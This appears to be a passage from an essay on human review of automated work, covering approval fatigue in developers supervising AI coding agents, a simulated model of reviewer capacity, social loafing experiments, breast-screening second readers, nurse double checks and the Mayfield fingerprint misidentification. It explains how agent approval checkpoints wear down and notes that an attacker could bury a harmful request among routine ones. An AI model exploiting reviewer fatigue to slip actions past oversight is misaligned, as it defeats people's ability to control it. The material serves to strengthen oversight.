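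The fall from 17% to 5% is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in people supervising an agent, though it might also reflect differences between testers unless the dangerous command appeared at a random time for each one. The fall accounts for few of the misses. If testers had stayed at the early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and still have approved 874. Even early on, testers missed most of the commands, perhaps because they were used to clicking "approve" in their ordinary work, or because they didn't care about the outcome when the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic published these results to explain its switch to auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

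In a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review (*From Delegation to Action Approval*). Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often than others. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported. The survey also took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether scrutiny fades. But it suggests that a team should not assume that a careful code reviewer will also approve commands carefully. This matters because a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code.

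*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep a project moving rather than from growing trust. An agent designed to ask less often once a user has approved something many times might therefore be treating fatigue as consent.

Many users eventually remove the checkpoint. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and that nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows certain commands. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically,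 a setting some users chose to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. For instance, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between fatigue and security. "Always allow" buttons spare the user repeated requests but widen what the agent may do without making this obvious. The study also found that most approval requests in real products show only the raw command on a single line, the least informative of the common formats.

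### When asking more often makes a system less safe

If reviewers tire, each unnecessary request uses up attention that a later, dangerous one will need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this effect. An automated guard scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a person. The person's reliability after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

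The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%, where it stays. With C = 25, it reaches 20% at the 65th request.

Dangerous actions can now get through if the guard sends too few actions for review, or if it sends so many that the reviewer wears out. Turan tested different thresholds on 125 actions and got these results.

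| Requests before reliability falls (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The tired human in this table is simulated. Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from people, and states that the result follows from that choice. The guard's risk scores are real outputs of simple rules and an AI model, but Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous, and deliberately included many hard cases. Turan also reports that three reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, but these were AI models playing different personalities, so that finding isn't about people either. The simulation still raises the possibility that an attacker could hide a harmful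 request among many routine ones.

Whether it is safer to send the reviewer fewer requests depends on how well the guard chooses them. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, of which 10 are dangerous and spread evenly, and the reviewer follows Turan's curve with C = 25. If the reviewer sees all 100, about 4.4 dangerous requests get through. If the guard sends only 25, including 8 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer is still fresh enough to catch all 8, and only the 2 that weren't sent get through. But if those 25 include only 5 of the dangerous requests, the other 5 get through, which is worse than sending everything.

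The benefit of cutting the number of requests also depends on how good a fresh reviewer is, and the model assumes a much higher detection rate than Anthropic's experiment found. If detection starts at 17% and falls steadily to 5% over the first 50 requests, about nine of the ten dangerous requests get through whether the reviewer sees all 100 requests or only the well-chosen 25. For people like those testers, cutting the number of requests would achieve little by itself. It might still help over months by preventing the habit from forming, but no experiment has tested that.

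### Reviewers who tire at the same time

The idea behind CO-OPS applies to any pair of checkpoints. If two reviewers each spend half their time fresh and half tired, and their misses are otherwise independent, tiredness is a common cause of misses when both are tired on the same cases. The table compares this arrangement with one in which a fresh reviewer always backs up a tired one.

| Miss rate when fresh and when tired | Both miss, if they tire on the same cases | Both miss, if one is always fresh |
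|---|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 15% and 15% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 83% and 95% | 79.6% | 78.9% |

In the first row, staggering the reviewers removes more than half of the joint misses, even though neither reviewer gets any better. In the second row, detection does not fade, as CO-OPS seems to have found, so staggering has no effect. The last row uses the rates from Anthropic's experiment. Those reviewers do tire, but they miss so much when fresh that staggering hardly matters.

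A team should therefore find out how its reviewers perform at the start of a session before it rearranges their schedules. If they already miss most dangerous commands, the team will gain more from showing them what a command would do and not asking about harmless ones than from staggering their sessions. Staggering is worthwhile when reviewers perform well while fresh and clearly worse when tired. That could happen when two people watch agents through the same night shift, or when a developer and a colleague work through a long queue of requests on the evening before a release.

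Staggering the reviews takes little effort in such cases. The second reviewer can start from the other end of the queue, although some CO-OPS readers found this awkward because they also had to reverse the paperwork. The deletion script doesn't need to run tonight, so the colleague can check the list of accounts first thing in the morning.

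## Does a second human reviewer catch what the first one missed?

The colleague who checks the list of accounts in the morning will be rested but will also know that the developer has already approved the script. This could make the colleague more careful, since two people will now answer for any mistake, or less careful, since somebody has already looked. In most laboratory experiments, people become less careful. But in breast screening, second readers catch hundreds of cancers a year that first readers missed.

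### Two-person crews in a flight simulation

Skitka's second experiment, in which the "Verify" prompt had little effect, also tested whether a second person helps. It compared 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot solved multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told both students they were responsible for watching the gauges and the map.

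Earlier research gave reasons to expect either result. People often perform better in company, an effect called social facilitation. In a 1920 experiment, 93% of participants thought of more word associations with others present than alone. But people who share a task often put in less effort, which is called social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people spotting brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

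In the flight simulation, adding a second person made no significant difference to how many events crews missed when the aid failed to announce them, or to how many of its wrong directives they followed. On average, crews of one or two missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives.

The study could have failed to detect a small benefit. Judging by how widely the scores varied, pairs would have needed to miss about 0.7 fewer events than individuals for the difference to be significant. But if the two students in each pair had missed events independently, the difference would have been about twice that, with individuals missing roughly 2.6 events and pairs 1.1. The second student therefore gave much less protection than an independent reviewer would have.

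The reason is less clear, because Skitka recorded each crew's responses but not where each person was looking. The co-pilots may have loafed or been absorbed in the multiplication. The pilots may also have relaxed because someone else was watching. The companion study of professional pilots doesn't settle the question, because it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

### The Berlin experiments on shared monitoring

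Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin measured effort directly in a 2016 experiment, described in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey). The 36 participants, all but one of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, changed coolant and supervised an automated system that diagnosed problems in reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two readings.

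Some participants worked alone. Others believed a partner at the next desk was supervising the same automated system and the researchers would evaluate only the team's result. A movable wall separated the desks, and the participants were not allowed to talk. The system made 144 diagnoses in 48 minutes, all correct, so the experiment measured how much participants checked, not how many errors they caught.

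| Who checked | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 |
| One person who believed a partner was also checking | 84.56 |
| Two such people, counting a check by either | 125.00 |
| Two independent people who each check as much as someone alone (calculated) | About 137 |

People who thought they had a partner made about a quarter fewer checks than people working alone. They also checked slightly less as the session went on, while those working alone checked slightly more. But the two groups reported similar motivation, so asking reviewers whether they still take the job seriously may not reveal loafing.

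Two people together checked about 13 more diagnoses than one person working alone, roughly half of what a second, equally diligent person would have added. The shortfall did not come from both people skipping the same diagnoses. Each person skipped 41%, so if they had skipped at random, 17% would have been skipped by both, but only 13% were. Two reviewers can therefore be statistically independent and still give less protection than one would predict from their individual records, because those records come from working alone.

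The pairs' lead over people working alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person, but 36 participants are too few to distinguish a modest benefit from none. The pairs were ahead in the first eight minutes, and most of their lead disappeared as the people working alone checked more.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two further experiments, in which the automation sometimes failed. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs of them did no better than one person working alone. Participants who shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards checked about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals.

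Since both groups had partners and differed only in the feedback they expected, the result is good evidence that loafing caused the loss and that an organisation can prevent it. Cymek and colleagues cite a theory by Karau and Williams that explains why feedback might matter. It holds that people work hard on a shared task only as far as they expect their own effort to affect an outcome they care about. If one careful person can check everything, a second person's effort seems to add little. The developer and the colleague can each reason this way about the other.

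If each reviewer catches 25% fewer errors when working with a partner, the loss does the most harm when reviewers are good. Someone who catches 60% of errors alone would catch 45% with a partner, and two such reviewers, if independent, would together catch 70%. Someone who catches 95% alone would catch 71% with a partner, and two would together catch 92%, fewer than one alone. The second reviewer stops being useful once a lone reviewer catches more than about 89%.

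These experiments can't show how large the effect is in real workplaces. The participants were mostly students who had just met their partners, the 2016 session lasted less than an hour, and no real plant was at risk. Professionals with reputations to protect might loaf less. But colleagues who have worked together for years have better reasons to trust each other's checks, and much more time to get into the habit of relying on them. The experimental setup also prevented participants from doing some of the most useful things colleagues do, such as asking an awkward question or noticing that the other person has stopped looking. People may also respond differently to a human partner than to a machine, which is why *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) examines loafing by people who work with a robot.

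### Sagan's argument about adding people

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, experts told the US Congress that nuclear facilities needed more guards. In his 2004 paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure.

Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards may reduce security. A larger force is more likely to include someone who secretly works for the attackers, and one such insider might defeat all the other guards. Guards may also shirk because they expect others to do the work. Finally, an organisation that feels better protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested these ideas in *How a System Backfires*, using a computer simulation of a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three.

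To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a single guard stops an attack 75% of the time, and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With n guards, each one's effectiveness is

e = 0.75 − 0.15(n − 1)

and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had published data on how strong the effect is, and showed how much the answer depends on the strength assumed. The table gives the force's chance of success under Sagan's assumption, under two of Bunn's alternatives, and with no shirking.

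| Guards | No shirking | Each new guard takes 15 points off everyone | Each new guard takes 15% off everyone | Each new guard takes 5% off everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | Almost 100% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are best, five are worse than one, and six are useless. Bunn found this implausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think guards become useless after the first few. In Bunn's versions, adding guards eventually achieves little but never causes security to collapse.

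The Berlin experiments provide some of the missing data, at least for people who check automation. People with a partner checked about a quarter less, a larger effect than any in the table. If every further person had the same effect, a team whose members each catch 75% alone would catch the most with two people, 81%, and a third would add nothing. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in the experiments had more than one partner.

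Bunn also pointed out that adding guards can weaken an organisation's guard force if, for instance, it makes the existing guards work longer hours or hires in a hurry. A software company that requires a second approval without giving anyone time for it has the same problem, because its reviewers now have twice as many pull requests to read. But a larger force can also post two people wherever a single insider could cause a disaster. Bunn recommended using mock attacks on facilities, rather than theory, to settle whether adding guards helps.

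### What second readers add in breast screening

The best field evidence comes from the English breast screening programme. If the two specialists who read a woman's mammograms disagree about whether to recall her for further tests, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small group decides. The CO-OPS trial, which found no benefit from having the two specialists read in opposite orders, also produced a large record of each specialist's decisions.

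*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers a year of screening records for 805,206 women at 33 centres. Screening found 7,055 cancers. Only the second reader had spotted 627 of them (8.9%), or about one for every 1,280 women screened.

| Whose decision counts | Women recalled |
|---|---|
| The first reader's | 4.76% |
| Either reader's | 6.19% |
| Both readers', after arbitration | 4.08% |

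With a second reader and arbitration, the programme found more cancers and recalled fewer women than the first readers would have alone. A second reader would normally be expected to increase both cancers found and false alarms.

The additional cancers were less advanced on average. The invasive ones measured 14.2 mm across, compared with 16.7 mm for the rest, and 30.5% of the additional cancers were still confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the rest. Finding a cancer early can save a life, but the figure of 627 is not a count of lives saved, because some of these cancers would never have caused harm and the women who have them may go through unnecessary treatment.

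Second readers also did much worse on the cases that first readers had missed. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed CO-OPS data on 1,119,191 women, 11,860 of whom had a cancer detected at screening or diagnosed within the next three years. Their figures imply that second readers detected 79% of all these cancers but only 28% of the 3,077 that first readers had not detected. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because some of the cancers diagnosed later were invisible or did not yet exist at the time of the mammogram. The rest is what Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts when some cases are harder than others for everyone.

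*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) examines a Dutch breast screening programme that recalled a woman if either reader wanted it, without arbitration. Among 99,013 mammograms, the first readers' decisions led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second readers added 82, an increase of 13%, but they also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer. Coolen and colleagues considered these additional false positives acceptable given the extra cancers found.

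Neither country's figures show how well a reader would do if no second reader followed, and Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently in that case. If first readers relax because they know someone else will look, as the Berlin students did, then a reader working alone would have caught some of the cancers credited to second readers. Only an experiment in which some readers work alone could show how many.

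### Double-checking of medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double check, each nurse works through the prescription, the drug and the dose separately. In a primed check, the first nurse passes on information that can influence the second, for example by saying "that's five milligrams, isn't it?" while holding out the syringe.

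Nearly all the required double checks at one children's hospital were primed rather than independent. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses, of which 3,563 required a double check under hospital rules. Nurses did a primed check on 92.5% of those 3,563 doses and an independent check on 36 (1.0%). For the remaining 6.5%, they did an incomplete check or none.

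Where the rules required a double check, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and errors, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher odds. Nurses nearly always complied, so the comparison group had only 231 doses. The 36 independent checks were also too few to show whether independent checking works. The study is better evidence of how people carry out a double-checking rule than of what the rule could achieve.

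Nurses also double-checked 416 doses that didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for these than for other doses that didn't require a double-check. Perhaps a check works better when someone asks for it because they want a second opinion. But the nurses chose which doses to check, so those doses may have differed in other ways.

Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, which makes independent checks hard to fit in. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* and found that nurses skipped checks because they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, worked in crowded medication rooms, couldn't find a free colleague or saw little risk. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes primed checks as a way to get the two signatures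 the rules required. One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A developer approving the fifty-first list from the same agent probably reasons in a similar way.

Trials have given mixed results. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. The largest trial it covers involved 129,234 doses on wards for older patients. Double-checking reduced recorded errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses, or one fewer error for about every 1,160 doses. At 6.4 minutes a check, preventing one error would take about 124 hours. The true figure is probably lower, because the trial counted only errors that appeared in charts or incident reports and must have missed many others.

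Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, planted errors in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. Without a double check, 9% noticed a wrong dose and 54% noticed a wrong drug. With one, only 33% noticed the wrong dose, but all noticed the wrong drug. The benefit appears large, but the nurses double-checked insulin and single-checked a sedative, and they may be more careful with insulin. The groups were also too small for a precise estimate.

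A newer simulation suggests the opposite. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026) randomly assigned 82 nurses from two children's hospitals to check medicines alone or to carry out independent double checks. According to *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article by the researchers in Hospital + Healthcare, nurses were 10% less likely to detect the planted errors when they double-checked, and less experienced nurses did not benefit from a second checker. The researchers attribute this to social loafing. If they are right, making two people work separately is not enough to prevent it, because each still knows that the other is checking.

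The same article describes a hospital that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase. However, fatal medication errors are rare enough that a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

Experts disagree about what hospitals should do. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, agreed that good studies were scarce but argued that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. Other researchers have registered a study with ISRCTN, a clinical study register, to test whether wards can safely replace some routine double checks with checks by one nurse. The two positions are compatible if hospitals keep the second check for the few medicines where a mistake could kill and give nurses enough time to do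 it properly.

### Why some second checks work and others don't

Second readers of mammograms clearly find things that first readers miss, while second checkers of medicines often seem not to. One difference is whether anyone can see how well each person performs. English screening readers receive regular feedback on their own results, like the Berlin participants who expected individual feedback and did not loaf. Two signatures on a medicine chart show that two nurses took part, but not which nurse would have noticed an error. This explanation fits the evidence, but the two jobs differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

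Reviews also differ in how much the second person knows about the first one's conclusion. In blind review, the second person doesn't know it. Cooper and colleagues compared English second readers who could see the first reader's decision with others who could not. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women either way.

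Second readers seem to have copied some of the first readers' alarms but not their all-clears. This is mildly encouraging for code review, where a colleague who sees that the developer has approved a pull request is seeing an all-clear. But first readers clear about 95% of women, so the second reader learns very little from an all-clear. A developer's approval may be more persuasive, especially if it comes with an explanation.

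Hiding the first reader's decision from the second had no clear effect on how many cancers the English programme found. In an earlier Dutch study, which Cooper and colleagues discuss, screening caught 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first decision and 76% when they could. The English centres chose whether to use blind review, and first readers at the blinded centres also recalled fewer women, even though they had no earlier decision to see. Some of the differences in recall therefore probably came from differences between the centres rather than from blinding.

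Copying matters in England because a second reader who goes along with a doubtful recall usually leaves no disagreement for a third person to arbitrate. In the 2018 analysis, at least one reader wanted to recall 49,857 women, and about 17,000 of them did not have to come back after arbitration. Hospital wards often have no equivalent of arbitration. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. The second nurse may then notice a mistake without preventing it. A code reviewer who objects to a senior developer's script can be in the same position.

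How much a second review catches also depends on the reviewer's skill. In a Dutch study of eight radiologists, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, second readers found 37 cancers that first readers had missed, and two specialised breast radiologists found 25 of those. An organisation that assigns second reviews to whoever is free may catch far fewer missed errors than one that assigns them to its best reviewers.

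How two people share the work also affects their accuracy. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to find misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. The study compared only pairs, so it doesn't show whether either method is better than one person checking alone.

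Participants were also more accurate when matching pieces of information than when analysing them. If the deletion script's developer asks a colleague to confirm that the code matches the plan, the colleague will probably do that matching task well. But the one-year login rule is in both, so this check won't catch the mistake. To catch it, the colleague has to ask whether someone who pays every month has really left.

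## Why do separate reviewers sometimes make the same mistake?

The colleague may ask that question and still approve the script. Because they know the developer has approved it, they may interpret the records in a way that supports that approval. Or the records may mislead any reviewer, for instance if a billing fault makes paying customers look as if they have cancelled. Hiding the developer's approval would remove its influence on the colleague, but it would not correct the records.

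It can be hard to tell afterwards which of these two causes led to a shared mistake. In 2004, four experienced fingerprint examiners matched a print from a terrorist attack to the wrong man. Investigators had access to nearly all the evidence but could not fully separate the two causes.

### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag that had held detonators, and sent an image of it to the FBI. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, ran the print through databases covering more than 47 million people. The software returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were on file from his military service and an arrest as a teenager.

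Green declared that the print matched Mayfield's. John Massey, a retired FBI examiner working under contract, verified the match, and the unit chief, Michael Wieners, agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May. Kenneth Moses, an expert whom Mayfield's lawyers had selected and the court had appointed, also concluded that the print was Mayfield's. The Spanish police then identified the print as Ouhnane Daoud's, an Algerian man. The FBI withdrew its identification, released Mayfield after 14 days in custody and apologised.

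The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, which investigates the department's conduct, explained the error in *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* (2006). The table shows how much each reviewer knew about earlier reviewers' verdicts.

| Reviewer | Earlier verdicts they knew of | What they did | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | None | Compared the print with the candidates from the search | Match |
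| Massey | Green's | Examined the prints, after waiting for Mayfield's original inked ones | Match |
| Wieners | Green's and Massey's | Reviewed their results without a full examination | Match |
| Moses | Apparently the FBI's | Examined the prints for the court | Match |
| Spanish police | The FBI's | Compared the print with Mayfield's | No match |

The Spanish examiners in the last row had the same misleading pair of prints and knew that the FBI had declared a match, but they still reached the right conclusion, so neither influence made the mistake inevitable.

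### How the examiners went wrong

Fingerprint examiners look for points where a skin ridge ends or splits in two. Green charted 15 points that the print on the bag seemed to share with Mayfield's. Once the FBI had Daoud's prints, investigators could see that ten of these points were real. Mayfield happened to have features in roughly the same places, with the same number of ridges between them. The Inspector General found no reports of prints from different people agreeing on more than eight or nine points.

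The other five points did not exist on Daoud's finger. Green had apparently seen them in the blurred print because Mayfield's clear one guided him. Before the search, he had marked seven points on the print from the bag. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of them, four of which he had originally marked correctly, and each change made the point fit Mayfield's print better.

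A developer reviewing an agent's plan can make the same mistake when the request is ambiguous. If the developer decides what "customers who have left" means before reading the plan, they may notice that the plan defines it differently. But if they first read a plan that counts anyone who hasn't logged in for a year, they may think the request specified that rule when it didn't.

The examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores. They counted the details that matched Mayfield's print and attributed the others to distortion. Wieners found one pair of dots very persuasive, but the dots were missing from another print of the same finger taken on the same day.

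One corner of the print on the bag plainly didn't fit Mayfield's finger. Under the FBI's own standard, a single unexplained difference ruled out a match. The examiners explained this one as a separate touch, possibly by somebody else, although the ridges ran smoothly from one part to the other. They explained the smaller differences in other ways. The Inspector General found each explanation plausible on its own but thought that together they required far too many coincidences.

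The nonexistent points may also have let the match skip a supervisor's approval. FBI rules required written approval from a supervisor for any match based on fewer than 12 points, and Green's five extra points raised the total from 10 to 15. But the supervisor would probably have been Wieners, who agreed with the match.

### The disagreement that changed nothing

On 13 April, the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Two days later, the FBI laboratory had not asked why, but it told the bureau's counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident" in the match. Wieners flew to Madrid on 21 April to explain the FBI's position. He later told investigators that he had not expected the Spanish to present theirs.

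According to the Inspector General, an FBI affidavit then described the Madrid meeting so ambiguously that the judge who issued the arrest warrant apparently believed the Spanish had agreed with the FBI. They had agreed only to examine the print again. An independent reviewer had caught the error a few weeks before the arrest, but the judge, who could have stopped it, seems not to have known that the two laboratories disagreed.

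The Inspector General blamed the laboratory's overconfidence in its examiners for much of this. After declaring the match, the examiners had also learned by April that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist, which probably made them less willing to reconsider. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have re-examined the match more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like "the Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements.

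### Did the verifier follow the first examiner?

Soon after the error was discovered, the FBI asked seven outside experts to review it. They concluded that the later examiners' knowledge of Green's verdict had "tainted" their examinations. The Inspector General, who had more time and more documents, did not find enough evidence for that conclusion.

There were good reasons to doubt that Green's conclusion had swayed Massey. Massey didn't depend on Green for work or promotion, and several colleagues said he would not let another examiner's conclusion influence him. He insisted on seeing the original inked prints, which suggests that he took the job seriously. Above all, Moses had no FBI colleagues to please and still reached the same answer. But Massey declined to be interviewed and left no notes of his reasoning, so nobody could check how he had reached his conclusion.

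Moses's error shows that an expert could misidentify this print without being under pressure inside the FBI. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of knowing the FBI's verdict, because Moses seems to have known it too. In a later talk, he described finding eight points in common and said that "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". He had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing that many. His account suggests that both the extraordinary similarity and the FBI's conclusion influenced him.

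Wieners was more direct, saying that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review. The Inspector General gave this little weight as evidence about verification because the rules had not required Wieners to verify anything, but an organisation counting the people who had agreed would still have included him.

The unit's wider record was also concerning. It had made thousands of identifications since Wieners became its head in 2001, but no dispute between an examiner and a verifier had reached him. The first examiners may have been very careful because they knew someone would check their work, or the verifiers may have hardly ever objected.

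To find out whether knowing the verdict mattered, someone would have had to show the two prints to several examiners who had never heard of the case. We can't tell from the available evidence how much each cause contributed. The causes may also have reinforced each other, since an ambiguous print makes it easier for an examiner to see what a respected colleague saw.

Suppose that first examiners make 100 false matches. Ten involve lookalikes so close that 80% of examiners would accept them, and the other 90 are ordinary mistakes that only 5% would accept. Suppose also that a verifier who knows the first verdict drops one in five of the objections they would otherwise raise.

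| Who checks the 100 false matches | Lookalikes accepted | Ordinary mistakes accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier who knows the verdict | 8.4 | 21.6 | 30 |
| One blind verifier | 8 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Two blind verifiers, either of whom can object | 6.4 | 0.2 | 6.6 |

Blind review removes most of the ordinary mistakes here but almost none of the lookalike mistakes. After two blind verifiers have checked the work, nearly all the remaining errors are lookalikes, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

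### What the FBI changed

*Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses* recommended making verification more independent because verifiers almost never disagreed and knew before they started that a colleague had found a match. It made this recommendation even though the Inspector General had not established that verification caused the error. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) found that the laboratory had made changes.

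| Part of the process | In 2004 | By 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the crime-scene print | No record required before the examiner saw a suspect's print | Examiner must finish and document this first, and record later additions on a separate photograph |
| Choosing the verifier | First examiner could choose | Supervisor chooses |
| Ordinary verification | Verifier knows the first conclusion | Verifier still knows it, but must document a separate examination |
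| Blind verification | None | Required when a case produces a conclusion about only one print |
| A verifier who disagrees | Supervisor could find another verifier without recording the disagreement | Laboratory must record the disagreement and blind-verify any match that follows it |

The documentation rule addresses an error that blind verification alone would miss. A blind verifier can reason backwards from Mayfield's print just as Green did, even without knowing about Green. Recording the features of the crime-scene print before looking at Mayfield's makes this harder to do and easier to detect.

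Blind verification takes time, so the FBI concentrates it on matches with the least other evidence. If three prints from a crime scene all match the same suspect, they are unlikely to all be lookalikes. With a single print, as in the Mayfield case, nothing else would expose a mistake. The laboratory therefore gives each single-print match both an ordinary and a blind verification.

The blind verifier must also be unable to guess the first examiner's conclusion. If examiners sent only matches for verification, the verifier would know that the first examiner had found a match. The Inspector General had suggested mixing in decoys, pairs of prints that do not match, but the FBI found good decoys difficult and slow to make. Instead, it mixes in real cases in which the first examiner ruled a suspect out or reached no conclusion. Supervisors pick a verifier from another team, who is less likely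 to have overheard talk of the case, and provide unmarked photographs. The examiners the Inspector General interviewed said they couldn't tell what the first examiner had decided.

When an examiner and a verifier disagree, the FBI still asks them to exchange notes and try to agree. The Inspector General had wanted new examiners to start again in these cases, out of concern that a verifier who objected might be "talked into" agreeing. Examiners told the Inspector General that they now felt free to disagree, and all those interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements. That is a healthier sign than the earlier absence of disputes, though employees may be reluctant to criticize their employer in interviews.

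The laboratory also used blind verification to recheck 174 earlier matches, each based on a single print and a database search, and confirmed all of them. This is good evidence that deference to colleagues had not produced many false matches. It is weaker evidence that similar prints from different people had not done so, because a print that would fool most examiners would probably also fool the person rechecking it.

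### How often do examiners repeat each other's errors?

Two large studies measured how often examiners make the same mistake without knowing one another's decisions. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011) describes the first, which was also the first round of Ulery and colleagues' retest study. In that round, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. The pairs from different people came from difficult database searches, so they resembled the kind of comparison Green had faced.

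Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues tested 156 examiners on pairs from the FBI's newer and larger search system in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025). Each examiner received 20 matching pairs and 80 non-matching pairs, and the researchers did not disclose the proportion (To and Cuellar, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, 2026).

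| Result | 2011 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| False matches | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| False matches repeated by another examiner | None | None |
| Wrong exclusions | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Wrong exclusions repeated by another examiner | More than independence would predict | 15% |

The error rates in the two columns are not directly comparable because the 2011 rates leave out prints that the examiner considered too poor to identify anyone, while the 2025 rates include every response.

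The results strongly support using a second, blind examiner to catch false matches. The 2011 study produced only six false matches, but an average of 23 people judged each pair, so there were more than a hundred chances for someone to repeat one. Nobody did, which suggests that a second examiner would repeat a false match of this kind less than about 3% of the time. On five of the six pairs, a large majority of examiners correctly said that the prints came from different people. In the 2025 study, one participant made most of the false matches. These errors seem to have come mainly from the examiner rather than the prints, so a different examiner is a good remedy.

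Wrong exclusions, or missed matches, follow a different pattern. Some pairs of prints were much more likely than others to produce them, often because distortion had changed how the ridges seemed to flow. The 2011 study estimated that two examiners would both wrongly exclude about 0.85% of matching pairs. That would still be a large improvement on one examiner, but the two examiners' errors would not be independent. In the 2025 study, if 15% is the chance that a second examiner repeats a wrong exclusion, it is more than three times the overall rate of 4.2%. A laboratory that had measured only false matches would therefore have overestimated how well its second examiners catch mistakes.

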